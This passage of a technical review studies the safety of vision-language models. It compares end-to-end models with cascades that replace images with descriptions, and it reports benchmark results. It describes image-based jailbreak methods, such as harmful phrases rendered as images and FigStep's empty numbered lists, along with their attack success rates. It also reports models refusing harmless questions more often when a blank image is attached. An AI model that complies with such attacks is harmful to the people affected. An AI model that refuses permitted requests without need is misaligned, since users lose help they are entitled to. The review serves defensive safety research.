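The descriptions mainly improved reading. On Mini-ARC, $p$ more than doubled while $r_1$ hardly changed. On ACRE, giving LLaVA-1.5 descriptions from GPT-4o removed every reading error in the sample and raised its score most of the way to GPT-4o's 93%.

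The share of errors that begin with a misreading can still overstate how much better perception would help. When GPT-4o had only the images on Mini-ARC, 39 of its 44 errors (89%) began with a misreading. But even if it had read every puzzle correctly, it would probably have solved only about half of them, because it would still have reasoned incorrectly about many of the puzzles it misread. Both models are old, so we can infer little about current systems from the rates themselves.

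#### Why training improves reasoning more than seeing

In *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, Xueqing Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned Sudoku grids and graph-colouring problems into images, so each image had an exact text version. This meant they didn't have to interpret reasoning by hand. Their two models, each with about 2 billion parameters, had to transcribe the image before reasoning. To measure reasoning alone, they replaced the model's transcription with the correct one and let the model continue.

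After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen3-VL-2B solved 18.8% of the graph problems. It transcribed 22.6% of the graphs perfectly and solved 31.0% of the problems when given the correct transcription. With the last two figures, the cascade formula predicts that the model would solve only 7% of all the problems (0.226 × 0.31) from correctly read graphs. Some of the remaining 12 points could come from faulty transcriptions, since a colouring may still be valid if the model missed one line of the graph. Graphs that are easier to read are probably also easier to colour, which would make $r_1$ on the correctly read graphs higher than the 31% measured on all of them. Multiplying two separately measured accuracies can therefore greatly understate a system's accuracy.

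Both forms of training improved reasoning more than perception. On Sudoku, supervised fine-tuning raised InternVL3.5-2B's reasoning accuracy by 44.8 points and its perception accuracy by 0.2. The transcription made up only 2.5% of the tokens in the Sudoku examples, so it had little influence on a loss averaged over all tokens. Xueqing Wu and colleagues gave the two parts separate weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = \lambda\,\frac{\mathcal{L}_p}{|p|} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\mathcal{L}_r}{|r|}$$

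Here $\mathcal{L}_p$ and $\mathcal{L}_r$ are the losses on the transcription and the reasoning, and $|p|$ and $|r|$ are their lengths in tokens. With the best $\lambda$, InternVL's overall accuracy on Sudoku rose from 0.8% to 14.6%, and a method that sets the weight automatically reached 19.0%.

The same reweighting made reinforcement learning worse. The problem there was that the reward depended only on the final answer, which is a weak signal for perception. By the cascade formula, a small improvement in $p$ raises accuracy by $r_1 - r_0$ times that amount, so when the reasoning usually fails even with a correct transcription, transcribing correctly barely raises the expected reward. Across the four combinations of model and task, the reward correlated at 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning but only 0.34 to 0.43 with correct perception. Adding a reward for the transcription improved overall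 accuracy by 2.0 to 6.0 points in three of the four combinations and lowered it by 1.6 points in the fourth. On ordinary benchmarks, with another model judging perception, accuracy rose by about 1 point on two tests and did not improve on a third.

A cascade can have the same problem. In RAPID, too, a good description earns nothing when the reasoner fails.

#### Training perception first

Juncheng Wu and colleagues looked for the same imbalance in a larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on three sets of visual mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5, as judge, attributed 86.9% of the wrong answers to perception errors. People agreed with 33 of the 40 judgements they checked, so the exact figure is uncertain. The figure also has the same limitation as the error counts for Mini-ARC.

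Their remedy is to train perception as a separate stage. They had a language model write questions from detailed captions, then kept those that a model answered correctly from the caption but wrongly from the image. These questions test perception, because the correct answer from the caption shows that the model can do the reasoning. Training used reinforcement learning in three stages: perception, reasoning about text, and reasoning about images.

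With staged training, the average score on visual mathematics rose from 45.2% to 51.1%, compared with 49.6% when the same data was mixed in one stage. Responses to the validation questions were also 20.8% shorter than with mixed training. But only the staged version trained the vision encoder, which may account for the whole 1.5-point lead.

Comparing different training orders gives a fairer test. Reversing the stages lowered the mathematics average from 42.3% to 37.7% for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only from 51.1% to 50.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Teaching text reasoning first and perception second worked about as well as starting with perception. Any benefit seems to come from teaching perception before visual reasoning. Most perception errors remained, however, with the judge finding them in 857 of 3,044 answers before training and 781 after the staged version.

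### When the missed detail is a hazard

In either design, a hazard missed at the start can lead to confident, well-argued bad advice. In a cascaded system, if the description omits the gap between towel and flame, the reasoner can discuss the heat setting and the amount of liquid in the pan, and sensibly conclude that ten minutes is fine. An end-to-end model that begins by writing that the area around the hob is clear can make the same argument. The user can't tell from the quality of the argument whether the system noticed the towel. More reasoning may make the advice more persuasive without making it safer.

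Jin and colleagues came close to testing this by covering the crucial part of each image with a mosaic. The reasoning models expressed more doubt about the image and their arguments, but often answered when they should have declined. OpenAI's o3 did better in one example, where it zoomed in on the covered area, found too little detail and refused to answer. An overlooked towel is a harder case because there is no visible patch to show the model that something is missing.

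A cascade makes it easier to locate the fault. The description contains everything the reasoner received about the image, so an investigator can compare it with the photograph. The describer failed if the description omits the gap or gets it wrong, and the reasoner failed if the description reports the gap correctly but the advice doesn't account for it. The investigator can also correct the description and run the reasoner again to see whether the advice changes.

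Xueqing Wu and colleagues could do something similar with end-to-end models only because their tasks had exact text versions and the models wrote their transcriptions separately. An ordinary end-to-end model may mention the towel and still answer from a faulty internal representation of where it hangs, or use a detail it never writes down. Its written reasoning can suggest where the error began, but editing that reasoning doesn't correct the image vectors that remain in the input. A cascade keeps its advantage only if someone saves the photograph as well as the description, since the description alone doesn't show what the describer missed.

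## Whether replacing the image with text restores refusals

An end-to-end model gets much of its ability to refuse harmful requests from its language model, which learned to refuse from text. If adding an image weakens those refusals, a cascade could be safer simply because its reasoner receives text, the kind of input on which it learned to refuse.

Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), some of whom later built RAPID, gave early evidence for this idea in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*. They tested five end-to-end models on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful written requests, each paired with a harmless photograph. Four of the five models gave harmless responses only about 20% of the time with the photograph, but all five came close to 100% without it.

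### How an image could shift a refusal

Gou and colleagues suggested that image vectors move a model's internal state away from the states in which its refusals work. Later researchers made this idea measurable with a refusal direction, which *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) defines at layer $l$ as

$$\mathbf{v}_l = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{harmful}}[\mathbf{h}_l(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{harmless}}[\mathbf{h}_l(x)]$$

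$\mathbf{h}_l(x)$ is the model's internal vector for request $x$ at layer $l$, so $\mathbf{v}_l$ is the average vector for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Adding a multiple of $\mathbf{v}_l$ to the internal vectors makes the model more likely to refuse.

In the simplest version of the hypothesis, an image adds the same vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the internal state for every request. A request's score along the refusal direction then changes from $\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{h}$ to $\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{v} \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta}$. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 1, and that a harmful request scores 3, a harmless question about a sensitive subject scores 0, and a request for a soup recipe scores −4.

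- If the image lowers every score by 2.5, the harmful request falls to 0.5 and the model complies.
- If the image raises every score by 2.5, the sensitive question rises to 2.5 and the model refuses it. The soup recipe, at −1.5, is still well below the threshold.

In both cases, the distances between the three requests stay the same, so the model can still distinguish them, but its threshold for refusing is in the wrong place. Subtracting $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ would correct the scores without retraining, and so would removing the image, as a cascade does.

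### Measurements of the shift

*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) tested such a correction. It attributes the weaker refusals to a shift in the model's internal vectors that makes unsafe requests with images look safe, and its method, ShiftDC, removes that shift. After the correction, models recognised unsafe requests with images about as accurately as they recognised unsafe text. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an early open end-to-end model, scored almost the same as before on general image tasks (30.4 against 30.5 on MM-Vet). This is good evidence for the hypothesis in that model, because the correction worked with the image still present.

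In other models, images push towards refusal. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) measured how well a refusal direction learned from text separates safe from unsafe inputs that contain images. In Gemma 3, even safe inputs with images pointed towards refusal, and the separation was close to zero. The cause was a component that safe and unsafe inputs with images share. Subtracting it moved unsafe inputs towards refusal and safe ones towards compliance. The result fits the idea of a common shift, but in the opposite direction.

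Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, tested the effect on behaviour by attaching the same blank image to every request. The text always contained the full request, so the image added no information. The table shows the percentage of harmless but harmful-looking questions that four commercial models refused, and the percentage of harmful requests they complied with.

| Model | Harmless refused, no image | Harmless refused, blank image | Harmful complied with, no image | Harmful complied with, blank image |
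|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 63 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 46 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | 34 | 11 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 13 | 14 | 13 |

Three of the four models became more cautious, and the main drawback was more needless refusals. Everyday instructions were almost unaffected in three of the four models, as the threshold account predicts for requests that score far below the threshold.

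The blank image had the opposite effect on two open-weight models, raising Pixtral-12B's attack success rate from 48% to 81% and LLaVA-1.5-7B's by 39 percentage points. Gou and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-7B for most of their detailed experiments, so the early evidence relies heavily on a model that refuses less often when shown a blank image.

Longer input does not explain these changes. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54% of harmless questions when they added neither text nor an image. Adding irrelevant text did not raise this rate, but adding a blank image that took up about as many tokens as the longest text raised it to 86%.

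A constant shift from image vectors is too simple to explain other results. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 percentage points more often with a black image than with a white one of the same size, so the shift varies with the image. A blank image hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate, but the rate rose from 14% to 40% when a system message told the model to respond to the text and disregard any attached file. Nothing was attached, so image vectors cannot have caused that rise. Zhang and colleagues also had no access to the commercial models' internal vectors, so they could not confirm the mechanism in those models.

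Judging by these numbers, a cascade built around Claude Sonnet 4.6 might avoid many needless refusals because its reasoner would receive no image, but it might also lose the extra caution that reduced harmful answers from 18% to zero. Adding a description of the image could change both rates, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that.

#### Harm in words and harm in pictures

Apart from the shift, a description might also help because models respond more reliably to harm expressed in words. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models with openly harmful written requests and several kinds of image. Five refused more than 90% of the time whatever the image was. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of the requests when there was no image and 76.9% when the image was harmful. In about half the cases where it switched to complying, it referred to the image first, so the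 image's content probably mattered as well as its presence.

When the written request was neutral and the harm was only in the image, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% for ordinary harmful pictures and from 61% to 100% for images of harmful text. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference inside the models, where openly harmful text reliably activated the computation that leads to refusal but risky combinations of image and text often did not. Adding directions derived from the harmful text made models more likely to refuse those combinations.

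In these cases, the model can refuse, but the image does not trigger the refusal. A describer could trigger it by naming what the picture shows.

### ECSO and its confounds

Gou and colleagues built a defence on their finding and called it ECSO, after their paper's title. It uses one end-to-end model throughout and needs no training:

1. The model answers the request with the image, as usual.
2. The model receives its own answer and judges whether it is harmful. If it judges the answer harmless, the user gets that answer.
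3. Otherwise, the model writes a query-aware description of the image.
4. The model answers again from the description, without the image. The prompt tells it to answer in a "HARMLESS and ETHICAL" way.

Only requests that fail the check in step 2 therefore go through a cascade. On MM-SafetyBench, Gou and colleagues compared ECSO with answering directly from the image. These are the harmless rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in per cent:

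| Image | Answering directly | ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 85.0 | 95.4 |
| Harmful phrase written as an image | 48.1 | 90.3 |
| Generated picture with the phrase below it | 48.8 | 86.4 |

The paper prints 31.7 and 32.1 as the direct averages for the two image types that contain text, but the individual results average 48.1 and 48.8. The table above uses the recalculated averages because they also match the printed gains of 42.2 and 37.6 points. On pictures with a phrase, the other four models rose from 44–54% to 79–85%.

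These averages cover eight of the benchmark's 13 scenarios. Gou and colleagues left out the other five, which include legal opinion and financial advice, because the models did badly on them even with text alone. Converting an image to text can't restore caution that the model lacks in text. On those five scenarios, LLaVA's harmless rate was 10.5% with text alone, while with pictures and phrases it was 2.2% when the model answered directly and 2.5% with ECSO.

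#### The safety instruction

The instruction in step 4 makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from removing the image. When Gou and colleagues gave LLaVA written versions of the harmful requests, with no image and no such instruction, its harmless rate was 81.9%. With ECSO, the rate was 86.4% to 95.4%, higher than it should be if ECSO only restored the model's text refusals. Gou and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction. They also tested the instruction with the image present and report that it helps but does not solve the problem.

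#### Questions that do not need the image

On VLSafe, ECSO raised LLaVA's harmless rate by 71.3 points, to 91.8%. The written requests in that set make sense without their photographs. One asks how to derail a train, which is reason enough to refuse, and the description that replaces the photograph adds only that a train is travelling through peaceful countryside. VLSafe therefore tests whether removing an irrelevant image helps, not whether a description is a good substitute for an image that matters.

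Another experiment suggests that removing the image contributed little to the gain even there. When Gou and colleagues kept the image alongside the description in step 4, the harmless rate was 85.6%, compared with about 20.5% for answering directly. ECSO therefore achieved about 65 of its 71 percentage points of improvement with the image still present. Most of the improvement must have come from the description, the safety instruction and the second attempt.

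Gou and colleagues nevertheless call the absence of the image the key to safer responses. The evidence for this is stronger on MM-SafetyBench, where leaving the image in lowered the harmless rate by more. The image in that benchmark contains the harmful content, so removing it is a different test from removing an irrelevant photograph.

#### Refusals lost during visual training

Visual training may also have weakened the language model's refusals in text. To check, Gou and colleagues replaced the language model in step 4 with the version from before visual training. On VLSafe, the harmless rate rose from 91.8% to 93.3% for LLaVA and from 81.6% to 89.0% for InternLM-XComposer. Removing the image therefore did not restore all the refusals lost in visual training, although the remaining loss was small for LLaVA. A cascade with a text-only reasoner would avoid this loss because its reasoner never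 goes through visual training.

#### The cost to ordinary questions

ECSO had almost no effect on scores for ordinary image questions, but it rarely used descriptions for them. The models flagged between 0% and 4.6% of their answers to these questions as harmful, so nearly all final answers came from the image. A cascade that always relies on the description could lower these scores more.

The method also depends on the self-check, since a harmful answer that passes it reaches the user. The five models each classified between 87% and 97% of 1,000 test answers correctly. The safe answers came from ordinary conversations and the unsafe ones from harmful requests, so a model could have done well just by recognising the topic. Images can also carry attacks that affect the description, so the description may not be safe to pass on.

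### Replacing images with captions in eight models

In *Think in Safety*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler test. They captioned each image with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, then gave eight end-to-end models the caption in place of the image. This is close to a matched comparison because each model was tested with both images and captions. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, where lower is safer.

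| Model | MM-SafetyBench, image | MM-SafetyBench, caption | JailBreakV, image | JailBreakV, caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.5 | 48.2 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| R1-Onevision | 79.6 | 65.0 | 32.1 | 23.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 59.6 | 48.6 | 15.0 | 9.6 |
| MM-Eureka | 60.1 | 50.2 | 11.8 | 10.7 |
| Kimi-VL | 47.7 | 57.6 | 22.5 | 19.3 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 61.5 | 55.7 | 33.9 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 38.5 | 58.5 | 5.7 | 44.3 |
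| LLaVA-CoT | 72.3 | 60.1 | 33.6 | 40.4 |

On MM-SafetyBench, captions made six of the eight models safer, by 6 to 18 points. Kimi-VL became 10 points less safe and Llama 3.2 Vision 20 points less safe, though these two had been the safest with images. On JailBreakV, every model became safer except Llama 3.2 Vision and LLaVA-CoT, which was built from it. On SIUO, which tests joint harm, four models improved, three got worse and one did not change.

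Lou and colleagues describe the result as a partial recovery of safety, with the Llama models as exceptions. Even with captions, the models still complied with 48% to 65% of the requests in MM-SafetyBench. The range was wider with images, from 38% to 80%, so the models seem to differ more in how they handle images than in how they handle text.

The rise for Llama 3.2 Vision on JailBreakV, from 5.7% to 44.3%, is the largest change in the experiment. JailBreakV consists mainly of attacks designed for text, so most of the harm is in the words whether or not an image is present. The rise may have occurred because an attached image makes this model more cautious, as a blank image did for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhang and colleagues did not test Llama, so this is a guess.

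The captions in this experiment were probably close to the best possible. A 72-billion-parameter describer wrote them for much smaller models, and it likely transcribes harmful phrases more reliably than those models would. A cascade with a weaker describer could restore fewer refusals.

### Comparing images and descriptions in SafeCap

*SafeCap* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) compared three conditions on newer models. It tested two sizes of Qwen3.5, each in an instruction-tuned version and a base version, which has not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the first condition, the model answered from the image. In the second, it wrote a description and then answered with the image still available. In the third, a text-only reasoner received the description and the question.

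The safety score averages five benchmarks, including MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and MSSBench. The usefulness score averages six tests of image understanding and instruction following. Higher is better for both. No model had yet received SafeCap's training.

| Model | Safety: image | Safety: description and image | Safety: description alone | Usefulness: image | Usefulness: description and image | Usefulness: description alone |
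|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 51.2 | 42.0 | 38.7 | 48.5 | 45.6 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B base | 35.0 | 41.7 | 38.8 | 46.2 | 39.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.0 | 50.4 | 39.4 | 56.4 | 52.0 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B base | 38.3 | 40.4 | 42.8 | 53.3 | 53.1 | 44.3 |

Replacing the image with the description lowered the safety scores of the two instruction-tuned models by 12.5 and 17.6 points and raised those of the two base models by 3.8 and 4.5 points. Usefulness fell for all four models, by 5 to 11 points.

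The same text-only model, Qwen3-4B, did the reasoning in every description-alone result, which explains why those safety scores range only from 38.7 to 42.8, while the scores with images range from 35.0 to 57.0. The description-alone scores mostly reflect how cautious Qwen3-4B is. Replacing the image with a description therefore looks safer when compared with a base model that has weak refusals, and less safe when compared with an instruction-tuned model that has stronger ones.

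Ma and colleagues confirmed that the choice of reasoner affects safety. They kept the same image descriptions, written by a SafeCap-trained model, and replaced Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-14B as the reasoner. The average safety score rose from 39.6 to 44.3, with gains on all five benchmarks.

Lost visual detail could also explain part of the fall for the instruction-tuned models, since some benchmarks depend on what the image shows. It is a less convincing explanation for FigStep, where the harmful content is a written phrase that a describer only has to copy. Qwen3.5-4B's FigStep score still fell from 63.8 with the image to 42.8 with the description alone.

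A model that gives less useful answers can also look safer than it is. On FigStep, the smaller base model scored 50.2 when it described the image first and 32.4 when it answered directly. Ma and colleagues found that the model often described the empty numbered list in the image without attempting the harmful task. They treat the higher score as an artefact, not as evidence of safe behaviour.

### Does safety follow the channel of training?

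These results suggest that a system refuses most reliably when harmful content comes in the same form, text or images, as its safety training. If so, replacing an image with a description should improve refusals when the reasoner has had good safety training on text and the end-to-end model has had little on images, and should weaken them when the reverse is true. This is an inference, because none of the studies changed only the form of the safety training.

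SafeCap's comparison is consistent with the inference but can't establish it. Instruction tuning is associated with an 18.7-point higher safety score when Qwen3.5-4B has the image. The description-alone score shows no such difference, but this is to be expected because a different model writes the answer. A better test would have Qwen3.5-4B reason from its own descriptions without the image, but Ma and colleagues did not run it.

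The caption test by Lou and colleagues uses the same model for both inputs, and it gives mixed support for the idea that replacing images with text restores refusals. LLaVA-CoT is Llama 3.2 Vision with further training to reason about images. Its attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench is 34 points higher than Llama's with images, but the difference is less than 2 points with captions. On JailBreakV, its rate is 28 points higher with images and slightly lower with captions. The extra training seems to have removed refusals that applied mainly to images.

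R1-Onevision fits this pattern less well. On MM-SafetyBench, it is 13 points less safe than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built from, when given images, and 17 points less safe when given captions instead. Its multimodal training weakened refusals of text as well.

Two fine-tuning experiments show that developers can teach refusals for images directly. In one, Gou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on 232 image requests, paired with the safe answers ECSO had substituted for harmful ones, and on 150 of LLaVA's ordinary answers. When the model then answered MM-SafetyBench requests from the images, without converting them to text, its harmless rate rose from 48.8% to 81.4%, which was most of the improvement ECSO had achieved through text.

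The other experiment suggests that refusal may depend on the kind of request, and not just on whether the input is an image or text. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary questions about an image with grounding requests, which ask the model to locate something in it. Before fine-tuning, harmful questions moved Qwen3-VL's internal state towards refusal, but matching grounding requests left it closer to compliance. Both kinds of request included an image, so the presence of an image can't explain this difference. Fine-tuning on grounding requests moved the harmful ones from 0.23 to 0.56 on the study's scale, where higher is closer to refusal, and the harmless ones only from 0.15 to 0.25.

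The inference therefore has reasonable support as a rule of thumb, so a developer can't assume that putting a describer in front of a text-only reasoner will make a system safer. The cascade may refuse less than an end-to-end model that has had thorough safety training on images.

### Training a model to describe before it answers

SafeCap aims to get the benefit of a description while keeping the image. As in *Visionary-R1*, one model writes a description and then its answer. SafeCap trains this model with reinforcement learning on a public set of safety-related questions about images. For each question, the model writes eight responses, and each gets three rewards.

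The format reward checks that the response contains one complete description followed by an answer. A response that fails this check gets no other reward.

The answer reward depends on two scores from 0 to 5, both given by another language model. One score, $u$, measures how well the answer meets the legitimate part of the request, and the other, $h$, measures how harmful it is:

$$R_{\text{ans}} = u\,\gamma^{h}, \qquad \gamma = 0.35$$

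A fully useful and harmless answer scores 5. The same answer with slightly unsafe phrasing ($h = 1$) scores 1.75, and at $h = 2$ it scores about 0.61. A refusal that does not engage with the request has a usefulness of 0 and scores 0. A refusal that explains the danger and offers a safe alternative can score higher, so the scoring discourages the model from simply refusing everything.

As in RAPID, the description reward depends on what a fixed reasoner does with the text. Here Qwen3-4B answers the question from the description $c$ alone. The reward is

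$$R_{\text{cap}} = g\,u(c)$$

where $u(c)$ is a score from 0 to 5 for how much concrete visual detail the description contains. The factor $g$ is 1 if the model's answer and Qwen3-4B's answer agree on whether the situation is safe, and 0 if they disagree.

Each reward is first rescaled within the group of eight responses. The total then gives the answer reward twice the weight of each of the other two:

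$$A = 0.5\,\tilde{r}_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,\tilde{r}_{\text{description}} + 1.0\,\tilde{r}_{\text{answer}}$$

No judge in this process receives the image. If a detailed description of the kitchen leaves out the gap between towel and flame, both models could treat ten minutes as fine, and the dangerous advice could receive a high reward. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can't detect factual errors in a description. They inspected responses by hand during training and found no systematic pattern of invented details.

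#### What the training improved

SafeCap improves safety by 3.7 to 19.0 points, measured by comparing each model before and after training when it describes the image first. For the instruction-tuned models, this baseline makes the gains look larger, because before training they were less safe when they described the image first than when they answered directly. The table also shows the untrained models' direct answers for comparison.

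| Model | Untrained, answering directly | Untrained, describing first | Trained, describing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 51.2 | 42.0 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B base | 35.0 | 41.7 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.0 | 50.4 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B base | 38.3 | 40.4 | 59.4 |

Asking the instruction-tuned 4B model for a description made it less safe, and training only recovered that loss. After training, the 2B model was still 5 points less safe than the untrained version answering directly, although its usefulness score was 3 points higher. The base models gained 10 and 21 points over their direct answers, so SafeCap looks most valuable for a model with little safety training.

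The 19-point gain is substantial, and usefulness stayed at about 53. Supervised fine-tuning and a common preference-based method, applied to the same model with the same data and number of steps, reached only 43.2 and 41.4, respectively. But half of the gain comes from FigStep, where a description only has to copy out the harmful request. The score there rose from 35.8 to 84.0.

On MSSBench, the same model's score fell from 52.9 to 49.3. Half of the benchmark's situations are safe and half are dangerous, so a model that treated them all alike would score about 50. The other three models also ended between 49 and 52. SafeCap made models better at refusing harmful requests, but did not clearly make them better at recognising when the pictured situation makes an ordinary request dangerous.

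The description seems to contribute less than the direct training on safe answers. When Ma and colleagues removed the description reward, the safety score fell by 2.5 points, compared with 6.5 when they removed the answer reward. The trained 4B base model also improved from 38.3 to 50.8 when it answered directly, without writing a description. But when Qwen3-4B had to answer from the trained model's descriptions alone, its safety score was 39.6, lower than the 42.8 it scored with descriptions from before training.

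## How reasoning training changes the safety of end-to-end models

Training a model to reason can weaken refusals it learned earlier. Worked examples from mathematics, for instance, contain nothing to refuse. Researchers measure this effect by comparing a multimodal reasoning model with its base model.

### SafeMLRM's five comparisons

Fang and colleagues compared five reasoning models with their four base models (two of the five share Qwen2.5-VL). They tested ten kinds of harmful request, including illegal activity, fraud and financial advice, in a plain condition that used ordinary text and an attack condition in which an image carried the harmful content. The image was either a picture with a phrase, from MM-SafetyBench, or a numbered list with empty items, made by the FigStep method.

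The reasoning models had an overall attack success rate of 59.52%, compared with 28.22% for the base models, a rise of 31.3 percentage points. The rise is 25.9 points if only the final answers count. The abstract gives a rise of 37.44% "under adversarial attacks". The 31.3-point and 37.44% figures cover different conditions, because the 31.3-point rise fits the results for plain requests. Fang and colleagues do not show how they obtained 37.44%.

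Their harmfulness ratings, which run from 0 to 5, show how much the two conditions differ. These are averages over both benchmarks and all ten kinds of request:

| Reasoning model | Plain: base | Plain: reasoning | Attack: base | Attack: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 1.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| MM-Eureka-Qwen | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Mulberry-Qwen2-VL | 1.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
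| Mulberry-LLaVA | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Mulberry-Llama | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

The average rating rose from 1.8 to 3.0 on plain requests but only from 3.6 to 4.0 under attack. The attacks already worked on most of the base models, so reasoning training could not make them much less safe under attack. A 37-point rise in attack success would be surprising when the average rating under attack rose by only 0.4.

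The plain requests were text, so the weaker refusals can't be due to images alone. Reasoning training seems to have changed how the underlying language model responds to harmful requests in general.

Mulberry-Llama is the exception, with an attack success rate on plain requests 4.8 points lower than that of its base model, Llama 3.2 Vision. Fang and colleagues suggest that it could be a blueprint for safer reasoning models. The attack ratings are evidence against this, since they rose more for Mulberry-Llama than for any of the other four models.

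Another headline figure, a 25-fold increase in attack success, comes from one model and one kind of request. R1-Onevision complied with more than half of requests about illegal activity, while its base model complied with fewer than 3%. The ratio is large mainly because the base model almost always refused. On financial advice, the base models already had ratings of around 4, and reasoning training changed them little.

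#### Harmful reasoning followed by a safe answer

Some models reasoned harmfully under attack and then gave a safe answer. Fang and colleagues put the share of harmful reasoning that ended in a safe answer at 16.9% in their abstract, 16.23% in their introduction and conclusion, and 12.4% in their analysis. In the analysis, they also report that 90.9% of harmful reasoning led to a harmful answer, which leaves 9.1%. The true share in their tests was probably between 9% and 17%.

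Lou and colleagues measured the same thing on FigStep with five models and found shares between 9% and 25%. The opposite pattern was much more common. When the reasoning was safe, the answer was still harmful 65% to 80% of the time. Lou and colleagues describe cases in which a model reasoned little about the harmful request and then produced the harmful content directly in its answer.

The two studies differ on how closely answers follow reasoning. In SafeMLRM, 93.7% of harmful answers came after harmful reasoning. In Lou and colleagues' results for R1-Onevision, one of the models in both studies, the figure is 59%. The studies used different requests and may have used different thresholds for harmful reasoning, so neither percentage is a general property of these models.

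### Seven more pairs, and tests of hazard recognition

In *Think in Safety*, Lou and colleagues evaluated eleven reasoning models, and the base models of seven of them, on the five benchmarks introduced earlier. The table gives the change from base model to reasoning model in percentage points. A rise on the first three benchmarks means the model became less safe, and a rise on the last two means it became safer.

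| Reasoning model | Base model | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreakV | SIUO | MSSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaV-o1 | Llama 3.2 Vision | +3.6 | +15.5 | +7.9 | −3.2 | −0.7 |
| LLaVA-CoT | Llama 3.2 Vision | +29.0 | +33.8 | +27.9 | −10.2 | −0.6 |
| Mulberry-Llama | Llama 3.2 Vision | +11.6 | +26.3 | +7.5 | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| LMM-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +3.5 | +2.0 | +6.1 | −3.0 | +0.7 |
| R1-Onevision | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +5.0 | +13.1 | +19.6 | −12.6 | −1.1 |
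| MM-Eureka | InternVL2.5-8B | +0.8 | +0.5 | −3.2 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | Kimi-VL | +6.6 | +13.8 | +11.4 | +10.9 | +1.0 |

Attack success rose in 20 of the 21 comparisons, by 11.5 points on average. Mulberry-Llama became less safe on all three attack tests, which agrees with its attack ratings in SafeMLRM.

SIUO and MSSBench test whether a model notices a danger in an ordinary-looking request. The results on both are mixed. Kimi-VL-Thinking gained 10.9 points on SIUO, and in one example it identified a risk in its reasoning that Kimi-VL's answer didn't mention. Lou and colleagues conclude that long reasoning can improve safety on such tests, but nearly all the evidence comes from Kimi-VL-Thinking. The only other model to improve on SIUO was Mulberry-Llama, by 0.6 points, and models lost 2.5 points on average. Lou and colleagues also say that LMM-R1 and MM-Eureka improved, but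 their table shows only one gain for either model, 0.7 points for LMM-R1 on MSSBench.

Kimi-VL-Thinking shows that a model can get better at noticing hazards but worse at refusing openly harmful requests, a difference that a single safety score would hide.

#### The training method seems to matter

LLaVA-CoT, Mulberry-Llama and LlamaV-o1 all started from Llama 3.2 Vision, but their average rises on the attack tests were 30, 15 and 9 points. These differences suggest that learning to reason is not enough by itself to remove refusals.

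The two models that changed least, MM-Eureka and LMM-R1, were trained through reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists the three Llama-based models among those fine-tuned on worked reasoning. Fine-tuning on whole responses may overwrite more of a model's earlier behaviour than reinforcement learning does. In the perception results described earlier, models trained only with reinforcement learning also had smaller losses.

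Reinforcement learning does not reliably protect refusals. The version of MM-Eureka in SafeMLRM, built on Qwen2.5-VL, changed little under attack but became much less safe on plain requests. Seven models are too few to settle how reinforcement learning affects safety, since they also differ in data and starting point.

### Newer models and the result in DeepSight

In *DeepSight*, however, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (February 2026) found that reasoning models were safer on average. They tested 13 end-to-end models, and the average safety rate was 56.3% for reasoning models and 53.8% for the others. They attribute the advantage to reasoning that checks the image against the text, which could help when a harmful request is split between the two.

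*DeepSight*'s results may differ from those of the earlier studies because most of its models are newer. They include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, whose developers may have put more effort into safety after reasoning training. The choice of tests may also explain the difference. *DeepSight* uses only one of Lou and colleagues' three attack benchmarks, MM-SafetyBench, but it includes both SIUO and MSSBench, where reasoning training did less damage.

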